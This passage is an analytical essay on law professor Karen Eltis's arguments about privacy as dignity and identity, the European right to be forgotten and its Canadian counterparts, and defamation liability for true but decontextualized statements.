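# Karen Eltis on Privacy, Dignity and Artificial Intelligence

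## Two legal ideas of privacy and Eltis's case for dignity

Karen Eltis is a professor of law in the Civil Law Section of the University of Ottawa who writes about how digital technology affects privacy, reputation and the courts. Since 2008 she has argued that common-law countries should borrow from Quebec and continental Europe the idea that privacy protects a person's dignity and control of identity, rather than a secluded space or property. She practised as a litigator in New York before joining the faculty, according to the University of Ottawa's page *Karen Eltis*. She later wrote the book *Courts, Litigants and the Digital Age* and co-wrote the Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines on using artificial intelligence in courts. By 2017 she also had funding for research on artificial intelligence and expression, as she notes in her defamation article *Is "Truthtelling" Decontextualized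 Online Still Reasonable?* (2017).

### Common law and civil law

The common law is the legal tradition of England, the United States and most of Canada. Judges developed it largely case by case. Someone who sues over a tort (a private wrong) normally has to fit the complaint into a recognised cause of action, such as trespass or defamation, and prove each of its elements. The civil law, the tradition of Quebec and continental Europe, starts from a code of general principles. Under article 1457 of the Civil Code of Québec, anyone who injures another through fault must compensate the victim, who does not have to show that the wrong belongs to a specific named category.

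Canada has both civil law and common law. Quebec settles private disputes under its Civil Code, the other provinces use the common law, and the Supreme Court of Canada hears appeals from all of them. In a lecture at McGill University, *L'impact des nouvelles technologies sur les tribunaux*, Eltis mentions that she graduated from its law faculty. McGill teaches the two traditions together and calls the method "transsystemic". Eltis has adopted the word for her own work, in which she looks for points where the two systems could share a concept.

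### Privacy in the common law

The common-law idea of privacy goes back to "The Right to Privacy", an 1890 article by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. Instant photography and faster printing had made it easy to publish details of other people's private lives, while the law mostly provided remedies for injuries to body and property. Warren and Brandeis wanted judges to recognise a "right to be let alone", based on what they called "inviolate personality". Craig, in *Invasion of Privacy and Charter Values* (1997), reads this as a deliberate step beyond property, towards dignity and emotional well-being. American courts gradually accepted such a right, and by the 1960s they recognised four privacy torts: intrusion upon seclusion, publication of private facts, portrayal in a false light, and appropriation of a name or likeness.

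English and Australian courts refused to create a general privacy tort, and in 1997 Craig placed Canada somewhere between them and the United States. Four provinces had passed privacy statutes, but no appeal court in the rest of common-law Canada had settled whether such a tort existed. Aylward (2013), in *The Idea of Privacy*, credits one Ontario judgment with filling that gap.

In *Jones v. Tsige* (2012), the Ontario Court of Appeal recognised the tort of intrusion upon seclusion and awarded Sandra Jones $10,000. Jones and Winnie Tsige worked for the same bank, and Tsige had become involved with Jones's former husband. Over four years, Tsige used her work computer to open Jones's bank records at least 174 times, according to Mondaq's *Common Law Privacy Rights*. She did not publish or share the information, so the older torts offered Jones little. To establish the new tort, a plaintiff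 must show that the defendant intentionally or recklessly invaded the plaintiff's private affairs without lawful justification, and that a reasonable person would find the invasion highly offensive, causing distress, humiliation or anguish. Plaintiffs need not prove financial loss, but without such proof damages are capped at about $20,000.

The narrowness is deliberate, and it is the best argument for the common-law approach. A privacy claim nearly always restricts what somebody else may do or publish, and people should be able to know the limits in advance. The court in *Jones* confined the tort to serious intrusions into matters such as health, finances, sexual life and private correspondence, and excluded claims from unusually sensitive people. Austin, in *Privacy and private law*, finds a "containment anxiety" in common-law privacy judgments, a worry about where liability will end once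 courts allow it. She treats this as a problem of justification, but it is also a reasonable worry for a newspaper or an employer to have.

Much of the remaining legal protection depends on the reasonable expectation of privacy, a test that protects privacy only where a person could reasonably expect it in the circumstances. American courts use it to decide when a police search needs constitutional justification, and Canadian courts do much the same. *Conversations with the Common Law* explains that the test is also central to the privacy torts in England and New Zealand, and uses *Hosking v. Runting* (2004) as the New Zealand example. Mike Hosking, a broadcaster, tried to stop a magazine from printing photographs of his 18-month-old daughters in a pushchair on an Auckland shopping street. He lost, although the majority of the Court of Appeal accepted that a tort of giving publicity to private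 facts should exist.

### Privacy as a personality right

Six years earlier, the Supreme Court of Canada had decided a Quebec case about a similar photograph, *Aubry v. Éditions Vice-Versa* (1998). An arts magazine had published a picture of a seventeen-year-old sitting on the steps of a Montreal building without her consent. The Court upheld an award of $2,000, even though she had been sitting in a public place. It treated control over one's image as part of the right to private life and weighed that right against freedom of expression.

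The difference comes from the legal starting point. Article 3 of the Civil Code of Québec gives every person inalienable "personality rights", including rights to life, the integrity of the person, and respect for name, reputation and privacy. People hold these rights as persons, not as owners. *Personality rights*, a comparative overview, recounts that Otto von Gierke, one of the German jurists who developed the category, described such rights as having no monetary value of their own and ending with their holder's death. Nobody can sell or inherit them.

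Articles 35 to 37 of the Code contain the practical rules on privacy. Article 35 forbids invading a person's privacy without consent or legal authority. Article 36 gives a non-exhaustive list of invasions: entering a home, intercepting private communications, keeping someone's private life under observation by any means, and using a person's name, image or voice for anything other than legitimately informing the public. Under Article 37, anyone who compiles a file on another person needs a serious and legitimate reason and may gather only relevant information. They may not share that information, or use it for purposes inconsistent with the file's, without consent or legal authority.

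The Quebec Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, a statute that applies alongside the Code, binds private parties as well as the government. Section 4 protects dignity, honour and reputation, and section 5 protects private life. Under section 49, a victim of interference with these rights can have it stopped and claim compensation, and a court can also award punitive damages if the interference was unlawful and intentional.

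Quebec judges have interpreted these general words broadly. Trudel, in *Privacy in Quebec Civil Law*, lists conduct they have treated as a breach of privacy, including anonymous calls, false reservations in someone's name, and deliveries of unordered pizza or flowers. None of this discloses a secret, and some of it would fit only awkwardly within a tort based on seclusion. Trudel also lists wrongfully bringing up a person's past. In his account, the outcome depends on the person's situation and the extent of the public interest in the information.

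Germany reached a similar position by a different route. In December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court, ruling on a planned national census, derived a right of informational self-determination from the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the free development of personality. This right lets people decide, in principle, how others may disclose and use their personal data, but the state may limit it for an overriding public interest. It does not make people the owners of their data. The state must organise data processing so that it respects personal autonomy, a point that Eltis, in *The Anglo-American/Continental Privacy Divide?* (2016), takes from the American privacy scholar Paul Schwartz.

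France and Germany therefore place the right in different branches of law. In French law, personality rights are primarily private-law rights, which one person asserts against another. Modern German personality law gets its force from the post-war constitution, and the judgment that made informational self-determination famous was directed at the state. Eltis notes the difference in a footnote but treats the Continental tradition as one for most of her argument. The difference matters to a country choosing what to borrow, because the French model would mean changing tort law, while the German one would mean constitutional litigation or a data statute. Quebec combines elements of both in its Civil Code and its Charter.

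### Dignity and liberty

Eltis relies on a contrast that the American comparative lawyer James Whitman put into its standard form in "The Two Western Cultures of Privacy" (2004). According to Whitman, Europeans understand privacy as an aspect of dignity and want control over their public image, which the press has traditionally threatened. Americans, in his account, understand privacy as liberty, above all freedom from the state inside one's own home. The contrast helps explain why Americans are often more relaxed about what companies know than about what the police know. Kohl, in *The Right to Be Forgotten in Data Protection Law*, builds on it to argue that European data protection law, which covers even information already in public view, expresses the Continental culture of privacy.

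This division is still too tidy. The German census case was a dispute about state power, so fear of government is hardly unique to America. Warren and Brandeis, who founded the American right to privacy, wrote about personality and dignity. England fits neither side. In 2004 the House of Lords ruled for the model Naomi Campbell after a tabloid photographed her leaving a Narcotics Anonymous meeting. *Canada's Statutory Privacy Torts in Commonwealth Perspective* places the case at the start of a decade of new privacy torts. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, described the law as protecting human autonomy and dignity. Canada's Supreme Court has tied privacy to both liberty and individual well-being.

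Eltis concedes in her 2016 article that Canada is a hybrid, that Britain has its own law of confidence, that European privacy law is not uniform, and that she is working at "a high level of abstraction". But she still describes the Anglo-American conception as based on property, which is the weakest part of the contrast. A fairer criticism would be that common-law courts have often spoken of dignity while limiting the remedy to cases involving seclusion or secrecy.

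### The argument from shrinking expectations

Her main argument against the common-law test does not depend on Whitman. She first made it about American tort law in *Can the Reasonable Person Still Be 'Highly Offended'?* (2008), four years before *Jones*, and repeated it in *Breaking Through the "Tower of Babel"* (2011) and in 2016.

A court that asks what privacy a person could reasonably expect has to consider, at least in part, what the people around that person do expect. "The more we are watched, the less privacy we expect," Eltis writes, and people who don't mind surveillance come to assume that nobody else should mind either. The reasonable person in the test is a composite of such people. Once an intrusion that would have shocked people becomes ordinary, the court finds that nobody could reasonably have expected otherwise, and the next intrusion is judged against that lower expectation.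 If every shop on a street films its customers, a customer who objects to one more camera has little basis for a claim. Defining privacy as seclusion makes things worse, since technology also reduces the number of places where anyone can plausibly claim to be alone. Legal protection would then shrink as the means of intrusion grow, without any legislature or court having decided that it should.

The best reply to this argument is that the test does not measure what people actually expect. If it did, the logic would be hard to fault. In *R. v. Tessling* (2004), a case about police using a heat-sensing camera on a house, the Supreme Court of Canada called the expectation of privacy a normative standard rather than a descriptive one, so someone who fears that the telephone is bugged does not lose protection because of the fear. *Conversations with the Common Law* likewise links the tort test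 directly to societal values. English courts have shown what a normative test allows. In *Murray v. Express Newspapers* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that J. K. Rowling's small son, photographed in an Edinburgh street, arguably had a reasonable expectation of privacy there. Four years earlier, the court in *Hosking* had applied much the same test to very similar facts and reached the opposite conclusion.

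People may also expect less privacy without minding its loss any less. Craig cites a 1993 survey in which 60 percent of Canadians believed they had less privacy than a decade before, and 92 percent expressed some concern about it. In a bank's survey nine years earlier, 88 percent had called protecting personal privacy very important. These figures predate social media, and general worry in a poll differs from the expectation of privacy that a court considers, so they weaken the argument that lower expectations mean less concern but don't refute it.

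A narrower version of Eltis's argument is still useful. Judges who apply the test normatively can't rely on the word "expectation" to decide cases. They need some account of what people are *entitled* to expect, and dignity is one possibility. Without such an account, judges will tend to fall back on common practice, which technology changes. *Tessling* shows that a common-law court can resist this tendency, but it doesn't guarantee that the next one will.

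### The right to shape an identity, and the duty attached to it

Eltis's account of privacy has changed. In 2008 Eltis described privacy as a zone of intimacy whose limits follow from "the basic needs of personhood", and as a right to preserve a tranquil state of mind. This is fairly close to a right to be let alone. By 2016 Eltis described privacy mainly as the right to shape one's identity autonomously.

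The reason for the change is that many people no longer want to hide. They post photographs and opinions, and try to be seen. In Eltis's view, they fear having their image distorted. She borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "impression management", the everyday work of deciding what to reveal and to whom. A speaker can see who is listening offline, but online a search engine can put one old fragment of information at the top of the page, where readers may judge the whole person by it.

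She pairs this right with a duty, which she presents as typical of civil-law thinking, not to compromise one's own information unnecessarily and then hope that nobody misuses it. Two French employment cases illustrate the duty. In 2001 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for private disputes, barred employers from opening employees' private emails but did not explain how an employer was to recognise one. In 2009 it put the burden on employees to label the correspondence they considered private, a small step that preserves their right.

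This duty has less support in the civil law tradition than Eltis suggests. She quotes the Quebec jurist Adrian Popovici, who says every personality right has an active and a passive side, but his passive side is the duty of *other people* to respect the right. She relies mainly on French Senate reports for a duty on the holder. Those reports urge citizens to become protectors of their own data, but a policy of educating internet users does not imply that courts should make care a condition of legal protection.

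Such a duty may also lead to blaming victims. Eltis raises this point herself with the case of Andrew Feldmar, a Vancouver psychotherapist. In 2006 an American border guard searched for his name, found a 2001 journal article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s, and barred him from the country. Eltis acknowledges that some may blame Feldmar for what happened, and answers that much of the information about us online comes from third parties. That is true, but Feldmar wrote the article himself. It is hard to say whether publishing an honest account in an academic journal was unnecessary, and harder still to say this of someone who sends an intimate photograph to a partner who later posts it. A rule under which the first question is whether she should have sent it can draw attention away from the person who betrayed her.

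Eltis has a partial defence, because the duty covers only *unnecessary* exposure and she says that those who use information have duties too. Quebec law would also allow a milder version of the duty, since article 1478 of the Civil Code lets a court divide responsibility when a victim's own fault contributed to the harm. Carelessness could then reduce an award in a few cases without taking away the right. Eltis does not say which version she means, though the difference matters a great deal to a victim.

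### Is dignity too vague?

Critics of dignity as a legal standard have good evidence in Canadian case law. The Supreme Court once made human dignity part of its test for discrimination under the constitutional Charter of Rights and Freedoms. In *R. v. Kapp* (2008), it backed away from that approach, finding that dignity was abstract and subjective and had become an extra burden on the people it was meant to help. A privacy claimant who had to prove an affront to dignity could face the same burden.

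The vagueness of dignity is less of a problem in Quebec because judges there rarely have to decide whether something offended dignity in the abstract. They apply the Code's rules on consent, legal authority, the purpose of a file and the legitimate information of the public. Dignity explains why these rules exist and helps judges extend them to new facts. A common-law country that adopted the ideal without such rules would be left with a vague standard and would lose much of the predictability that *Jones* was designed to provide.

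The right to shape one's identity is also vague, and the Code does not resolve this. Eltis remarks that people want to present a version of themselves that they consider accurate, "whether it is in truth precise or not", and adds that a cynic would call this control over the ability to misrepresent oneself. Asking to correct a distorted picture is very different from asking to suppress an accurate but unflattering one. She quotes a French Senate report that denies any right to rewrite one's personal history, but her definition gives a judge no way to tell these two requests apart.

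### Companies and the 2020 Supreme Court decision

Eltis's 2016 examples of damaged identity include Tapeo29, a New York restaurant whose most prominent online review was dreadful while the reviews beneath it were excellent. She writes of protecting personal "and/or corporate" identity. The example illustrates well how ranking distorts, but it fits awkwardly with a theory based on human dignity, which a company does not have.

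The Supreme Court of Canada considered a related problem in *Quebec (Attorney General) v. 9147-0732 Québec inc.* (2020). A numbered company had done construction work without the required licence and received the minimum corporate fine of $30,843. It argued that the fine was cruel and unusual punishment, which section 12 of the constitutional Charter forbids. All nine judges held that section 12 protects only human beings. The five-judge majority began with the word "cruel" and tied the threshold for an unconstitutional fine to human dignity. They also refused to let the company rely on the people behind it, because a corporation has its own legal personality.

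The University of Ottawa's page lists this judgment among those in which the Court cited Eltis's work on privacy, but the work cited is her 2011 article on comparative constitutional law. Justice Rosalie Abella, writing for three judges who agreed with the result, used it to support the view that Canada's "living tree" approach, under which the constitution grows with society, helps explain the country's openness to foreign and international law. The majority objected to the prominence Abella gave such sources. Nobody in the case adopted or rejected Eltis's theory of privacy.

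The reasoning applies to her theory only by analogy, since a ban on cruel punishment is not a privacy right. Still, if only human beings have dignity, and a company cannot rely on its owners' dignity, then a right to identity grounded in dignity should also belong only to human beings. Civilian law can protect companies on another basis. Article 302 of the Civil Code gives legal persons the non-monetary rights that flow from their nature, and a business can have a name and a reputation to protect even though it has no feelings. Tapeo29's complaint about the order of its reviews would then concern reputation and trade, and Eltis would need a ground other than dignity to support it.

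## The right to be forgotten and the protection of identity

Eltis developed her account of privacy as control of identity in 2016 while arguing about the right to be forgotten, a right to have personal information erased or made harder to find. The European Union's highest court gave this right its best-known form in *Google Spain v. Costeja González* (2014). Eltis rejects the court's remedy, borrowing the American internet scholar Jonathan Zittrain's description of it as "a bad solution to a very real problem".

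### What the court decided

In 1998 the Barcelona newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of an auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still brought them up. He complained to Spain's data protection agency about both the newspaper and Google. The agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper, because it had published the notices lawfully, but ordered Google to stop linking his name to them. Google challenged the order, and a Spanish court referred the legal questions to the European Court of Justice.

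The judges held that a search engine processes personal data on its own account when it collects, indexes and ranks pages. It therefore has its own duties under data protection law, even if the original page is true and lawful. A person can ask for delisting, the removal of a page from the results of a search for their name, if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive. They don't have to prove that the link harmed them. The court added that, as a rule, the person's rights override both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page through a name search. The public's interest can prevail if the person has a role in public life.

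Delisting leaves the page online. Readers can still find it on the newspaper's site, or through Google if they search for the auction instead of the man's name. De-indexing goes much further, because it removes a page from a search engine's results for every query.

The Yale law professor Robert Post (2018) reports in *Data Privacy and Dignitary Privacy* that by September 2017 Google had processed at least 703,910 delisting requests, covering almost two million web addresses, and had delisted about 43 percent of those addresses.

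### The surgeon's search results

Eltis's main example of the problem is Hugo Guidotti Russo, a plastic surgeon in Spain. More than twenty years before she wrote, a patient accused him of botching a breast operation. The press covered the dispute, the two sides settled, and he apparently went on practising successfully. Yet a search for his name listed reports of the operation, some of them gruesome, above anything more recent about his work.

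Eltis argues that even if Russo was negligent, such a page gives a fragmented picture of his career. She calls this decontextualization, meaning that information loses its setting, so that even a true fact gives a false impression of someone. Search engines make it worse because they don't list results by date or in any other order a reader can check. Most prospective patients will stop at the first few links.

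### Does European law treat data as property?

Her central objection to *Costeja* is theoretical. She calls the right "procedural", meaning it sets rules for handling data instead of directly protecting a value such as dignity, and says it rests on "the impracticable idea that individuals 'own' data". She takes both points largely from a 2013 Tilburg University master's thesis.

The claim about ownership is mistaken. The court relied on two articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, one protecting private life and the other protecting personal data, and neither gives people ownership of information about them. Costeja had to show that the information met the court's criteria and could not demand its removal simply because it was his. Eltis also describes the right as a recent addition to the EU's 1995 data protection directive, but the directive had always let people have unlawfully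 processed data erased. The court's 2014 ruling was new in applying that rule to search results.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, doesn't fit her description either. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure on listed grounds, for example when an organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose. It also exempts processing necessary for freedom of expression and information, archiving in the public interest, or legal claims.

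Uta Kohl takes almost the opposite view. She argues that data protection is part of the Continental culture of privacy and that the law's technical vocabulary hides this. If Kohl is right, Eltis is asking Europe to replace the right to be forgotten with something that right already contains.

Post offers a better version of Eltis's objection. He separates data privacy, which governs how organisations handle records, from dignitary privacy, which protects people against communications that degrade or humiliate them. Data privacy gives people control over their data without requiring them to prove harm. In a dignitary claim, a court weighs the harm to the person against the public interest in the communication. Post argues that the judges in *Costeja* invoked both kinds and never decided which they were protecting.

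This distinction matters because rules written for databases assume that data have a specified purpose. An insurer can delete a file once it has paid the claim. Public debate has no such end point, and nobody can predict when an old auction notice will stop being useful to a historian or a voter. "Procedural" therefore describes a real difficulty with *Costeja*, though "property" does not.

### Google as judge of the public interest

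Eltis also objects that the ruling turned a mostly American company into an arbiter of the European public interest. The court told Google to take that interest into account but gave it little guidance. A Google executive said the company was "learning as we go", and in July 2014 it restored links to some news articles it had recently removed. Eltis points out that even constitutional judges, who have a mandate to balance privacy against expression, struggle to do so.

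She gives too little weight to what happens after a search engine decides on a request. When it refuses, the person can complain to a regulator or go to court, and the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Delisting request made to internet search engine* describes one such complaint. But these routes mainly help people who want a page hidden. The ruling gave newspapers no equivalent way to contest a removal, so a wrongful refusal is more likely to reach a judge than a wrongful delisting.

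Post, too, criticises the court for outsourcing enforcement to Google. But no court system could have given those 703,910 requests a first hearing. For ordinary people to be able to use the right, the company probably needs to make a quick initial decision, using published criteria and allowing either side to appeal. Eltis does not propose such a system.

### The balance with expression

Eltis's argument about free expression has more support in the *Costeja* judgment. Canadian courts use a proportionality analysis that gives neither privacy nor expression priority at the outset, while the European judges said that the individual's rights prevail as a general rule. Eltis concludes that *Costeja* puts privacy above expression and could upset the Canadian balance between them.

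Later cases have softened the rule without removing it. In *GC and Others v. CNIL* (2019), the European court repeated the presumption but also required search engines to consider whether a link was necessary for the public's freedom of information. An English judge had gone further a year earlier in *NT1 & NT2 v. Google*, treating the general rule as a description of how most cases turn out and giving the two rights equal weight. Two businessmen with old convictions had asked for delisting, and only one succeeded. European data protection law could evidently accommodate something close to the balancing Eltis wants.

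### Orders that cross borders

Eltis warns that *Costeja*'s influence was already spreading to Canada, and offers *Equustek v. Google* as evidence. Equustek, a technology company in British Columbia, sued former distributors for using its trade secrets to sell a competing product, but they kept selling online in defiance of court orders. Google voluntarily removed 345 pages from its Canadian results but refused to block whole websites worldwide. In 2014 a judge ordered it to do so, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2015, citing *Costeja* in support of the order's global reach.

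The Equustek case did not really involve a right to be forgotten. The company wanted to stop unlawful sales, not to escape an outdated story about a person. A judge issued the order, so Eltis's objection to private censors does not apply. The order also required de-indexing, a broader measure than the one in *Costeja*. A closer example from her article is a 2014 Paris ruling that ordered Google to remove defamatory links about the lawyer Dan Shefet worldwide.

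But she was right to expect conflicts between countries. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the *Equustek* order in 2017, and a federal court in California then blocked its enforcement in the United States. The European court was more cautious in *Google v. CNIL* (2019), holding that EU law does not require worldwide delisting, although national authorities may order it in a suitable case.

### What a personality right would change

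Eltis wants to replace *Costeja* with a personality right over how others portray one's identity. The injury would be the loss of meaningful control over that portrayal, whoever holds the data. French courts protected something similar long before search engines. Post cites a 1997 decision by an appeal court in Montpellier, which refused to recognise an absolute right to oblivion and left judges to decide case by case. They had to consider the newspaper's right to inform its readers, the seriousness of the acts, the time that had passed and any efforts at rehabilitation.

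Russo would have to answer different questions under the two approaches. Under *Costeja* he would send Google a list of links and argue that they were no longer relevant. Google would decide first, then the regulator or a court if he complained. He might well lose, because he still practises and patients have an interest in a surgeon's record. In 2014 Google's chief legal officer said that one factor the company weighed was professional conduct that might matter to consumers. If Russo won, the reports would no longer appear in searches for his name, including searches by patients with good reason to read them.

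Under a personality right, Russo would have to show that the results as a whole misrepresented him. A judge would presumably consider how prominent and old the reports were, how the dispute ended, how the reports had harmed him and what patients needed to know. The remedy could be milder than delisting, such as a lower ranking or a prominent link to news of the settlement. Eltis doesn't specify the procedure or the remedy, so this is only a reconstruction. This approach suits Russo's complaint, which is mostly about proportion, but he would have to pay for a lawsuit, and a court would have to supervise a ranking that changes constantly.

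Data protection law can also produce the milder remedy. In *GC and Others*, the European court said that when someone asks a search engine to delist reports on earlier criminal proceedings against them, the search engine must at least arrange the results to reflect the current legal position, with links to the outcome first. Europe adopted this rule while keeping the right to be forgotten.

A personality right is also unlikely to protect expression better. It can bind the newspaper itself, whereas delisting leaves the newspaper's archive untouched. Eltis quotes an account of German law in which people may shield even "hurtful truths" from public scrutiny. American courts would not find a personality right much easier to accept, either. In 1971 California's highest court let a former hijacker sue a magazine that had revealed his forgotten conviction, but in 2004 it abandoned that position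 because the US Supreme Court had given the press strong protection for publishing truthful information from public records. American courts rejected a dignity claim on free speech grounds, and changing the theory behind privacy would not remove that obstacle.

### The constitutional case against a Canadian right

In August 2016 Eltis submitted her argument to the federal Privacy Commissioner's consultation on online reputation. She urged Canadian policymakers to protect identity and avoid "property or procedural rights". Éloïse Gratton, a Montreal privacy lawyer, and Jules Polonetsky, who heads the Future of Privacy Forum in Washington, told the same consultation that importing the right to be forgotten would probably be unconstitutional.

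Gratton and Polonetsky base their case against a right to be forgotten on section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects publishers' expression and the public's access to information. A law that makes lawful, truthful articles harder to find restricts both. The government would have to justify the restriction under section 1 by showing that the law serves an important purpose, limits expression no more than reasonably necessary and does more good than harm. Gratton and Polonetsky doubt that it could. They argue that Canadians already have remedies for defamation and invasion of privacy, and that a right to be forgotten would leave private companies to weigh fundamental rights with little judicial oversight.

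A 2013 Supreme Court decision, which Eltis also cites, strengthens their argument. A union in Edmonton had filmed people crossing its picket line, and Alberta's privacy statute restricted what it could do with the recordings. The Court struck down the statute because it gave no adequate way to weigh the union's freedom of expression. A Canadian version of *Costeja*, with no need to prove harm and a presumption in favour of removal, would be open to the same challenge.

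The argument is less convincing against a narrower right. Defamation law does little for someone harmed by a report that was accurate when published, and the privacy tort from *Jones v. Tsige* covers intrusion, not the republication of old news. The government would have a much better chance of justifying the restriction if claimants had to prove serious harm that outweighed the public interest, and if the remedy affected only name searches.

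### Quebec's delisting right

Quebec has adopted a right of this kind in section 28.1 of its private-sector privacy statute, in force since September 2023. A person can ask a business to "de-index" a link attached to their name, which in practice means delisting it. If the publication is lawful, the person must show serious injury to their right to reputation or privacy. That injury must clearly outweigh the public's interest in the information and anyone's interest in free expression, and the request must go no further than necessary to stop the injury from continuing.

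The statute lists factors for weighing these interests, including whether the person is a public figure or was a minor at the time, whether the information is accurate and current, how sensitive it is, and how much time has passed. In criminal cases, a pardon is also a factor.

This test is close to what Eltis proposed, since it protects reputation and privacy and requires a real balance with freedom of expression. But even Quebec, the province most associated with personality rights in Canada, put the test in a data protection statute rather than sending every claimant to a judge. The business decides first, and the claimant can then turn to the province's privacy regulator.

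### The Privacy Commissioner's case against Google

The rest of Canada has no explicit delisting right. In June 2017, someone complained that Google searches for their name put old news of a criminal charge at the top of the results. Police had accused the complainant of not telling a sexual partner that they had HIV. Prosecutors soon stayed the charge after the public health authority was satisfied that the complainant posed no current risk. Most of the articles never mentioned this. The complainant said that a landlord had punched them over the allegation and that a co-worker had tried to get them fired.

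Google argued that the federal private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), did not cover its search engine. The Federal Court disagreed in 2021, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld its decision in 2023. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the Commissioner's conclusions in August 2025 in *Investigation and recommendations concerning Google search engine service’s compliance with its obligations*.

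The Commissioner rejected the complaint about accuracy because Google's results matched the articles and Google was not responsible for what the articles left out. The complaint succeeded under subsection 5(3), which allows a business to use or disclose personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Commissioner read this rule as prohibiting a search result for someone's name if displaying it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm that outweighs the public interest in finding the page by searching that name. The complainant was a private individual, the charge had not led to a conviction, and people interested in how the law treats HIV could find the articles with other search terms. The Commissioner considered recommending that Google rank the articles lower, but decided that even a link on a later page of results could do serious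 harm.

This reasoning is closer to the substitute Eltis proposes than to *Costeja*, which she criticises. It depends on harm, weighs expression and describes the information as going to the complainant's core identity. The core identity language comes from a 2021 Supreme Court decision on court records, so the resemblance is not evidence of her influence. The Commissioner also said that a claimant need not prove an affront to dignity because significant harm is enough, which avoids much of the vagueness in Eltis's own theory. Sookman (2025), a Canadian technology lawyer, says the Commissioner's decision generally aligns PIPEDA with European and Quebec law but finds parts of its interpretation problematic.

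Google refused to delist the articles. The company said that any right to be forgotten "should be determined and defined by the courts", in a statement quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Canadians can de-list some information from search engine results*. The Commissioner cannot make binding orders and had to ask a judge for one. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026) announced that request on August 28, 2026.

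Parliament could also settle the matter, but Bill C-27, an earlier attempt to replace PIPEDA, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. PIPEDA was still the federal law in late October 2026, according to the Canadian Privacy Law Blog. The Federal Court will consider the complaint afresh, and Google can renew its Charter argument there. The Centre for Free Expression (2026) thinks even an explicit statutory right might violate section 2(b). The Commissioner's best answer is that the order would leave the articles online and only stop searches for one private person's name from leading to them.

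## Reputational harm from true statements, search engines and AI

Eltis wants defamation law to cover accurate statements that do unjustified harm. She thinks this would deal with decontextualized information better than the right to be forgotten does, because courts, rather than search engines, would decide what counts as wrongful. She made this case in a 2017 background paper commissioned by the Law Commission of Ontario and published a revised version in the *McGill Law Journal* in 2018.

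### Truth at common law, fault in Quebec

In the common-law provinces, someone who sues for defamation has to show that the defendant's words were about them, reached at least one other person and would lower their reputation in the eyes of a reasonable reader. The court then presumes that the words are false, and the defendant has to prove that they are true. That proof defeats the claim, even if the defendant acted out of spite and nobody needed to know. Traditionally, a defendant who took care but got the facts wrong was still liable, except in a few protected situations, such as giving a job reference.

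The Supreme Court of Canada softened the rule on mistakes in *Grant v. Torstar Corp* (2009), where a businessman had sued a newspaper and its reporter over an article about a private golf course he wanted to build. The Court created a defence of responsible communication, which protects statements on matters of public interest if the defendant took reasonable care to check them. Judges look at how serious the allegation was, how reliable the source was, how urgent the story was and whether the reporter asked for the plaintiff's side.

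Quebec has no separate tort of defamation, so a claimant relies on article 1457 of the Civil Code and must prove fault, injury and a causal link between them. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Prud'homme c. Prud'homme* (2002). A town councillor in Repentigny, near Montreal, had criticized a court judgment that favoured several local landowners during a council meeting. He accused them of acting as property speculators for some of their land and as farmers for the rest. The landowners won $58,198 at trial but lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court also ruled for the councillor.

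The judges identified three situations in which a person who makes damaging remarks may be liable:

- The speaker knows the remarks are false.
- The speaker should have known they were false.
- The remarks are true, but the speaker had no valid reason for making them.

In Quebec, a statement is therefore sometimes wrongful even though it is true, and false statements are not always wrongful. A defendant who spoke on a matter of public interest can still use the statement's truth to show that there was no fault.

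Eltis overstates how far the rule protects false statements. She writes that "a lie, reasonably told in the circumstances" escapes liability, but a liar knows the statement is false, and the Court treated knowingly false statements as malicious. The rule protects people who made an honest mistake after taking reasonable care.

### A colleague's affair

Eltis gives the example of someone who reveals a colleague's extramarital affair on a social network. If the affair really happened, the colleague's defamation claim would fail in Ontario once the poster proved it. In Quebec, a judge would ask whether a reasonable person would have posted the news. The poster probably had no good reason to tell several hundred people about a private relationship, so the colleague could show fault fairly easily. The colleague would also have to prove an injury, such as humiliation or a lost promotion, and show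 that the post caused it rather than existing office gossip.

A few different details could reverse the result. If the colleague was a manager who had an affair with an employee whose pay he set, telling the personnel department would be reasonable. Telling the public would be harder to defend, unless the company had ignored earlier complaints. Eltis allows for such cases, but the poster has to guess how a judge will see the circumstances.

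Ontario judges have since begun to fill the gap through privacy law instead. In *Jane Doe 72511 v. N.M.* (2018), a trial judge awarded damages for public disclosure of private facts against a man who had posted a sexual video of a former partner. In *Yenovkian v. Gulian* (2019), another judge recognised a tort of publicity that places a person in a false light, which comes close to what Eltis calls decontextualization. Both torts require publicity that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. They might give the colleague a claim without weakening truth as a defence to defamation. The two judgments make Eltis's proposal less necessary than it was when she wrote it.

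### The proposal to Ontario and the Whatcott case

Eltis proposes that Ontario judge defamation by contextual reasonableness. The claimant would have to prove that making the statement was unreasonable in the circumstances and that it harmed their reputation. Truth would be one factor, and the separate common-law defences would disappear. Common-law lawyers would recognise this as a negligence standard. Eltis also describes it as turning responsible communication from a defence into a general standard of conduct.

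Eltis has two reasons for giving truth a smaller role. She thinks true information taken out of context can do as much damage as a lie. She also thinks the defence of truth is hard on defendants, since social media posts mix fact with opinion and people often can't prove things they had good reason to believe.

Her main Canadian example is a 2015 Saskatchewan case, *Whatcott v. Canadian Broadcasting Corporation*. Global News' *Saskatchewan judge says CBC defamed anti gay activist Bill Whatcott in 2011* reports that the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, showed a flyer in which Whatcott had printed a parody song called "Kill the homosexuals". The broadcast left out the second page, where he explained that he wanted gay people to repent, not to die. The violent phrase appeared for no more than five seconds, but Justice Richard Elson found this was long enough to make Whatcott seem to be inciting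 violence. He awarded Whatcott $20,000 in general damages and $10,000 in aggravated damages, according to Libel and Privacy's *Defamation Damage Awards* (2015).

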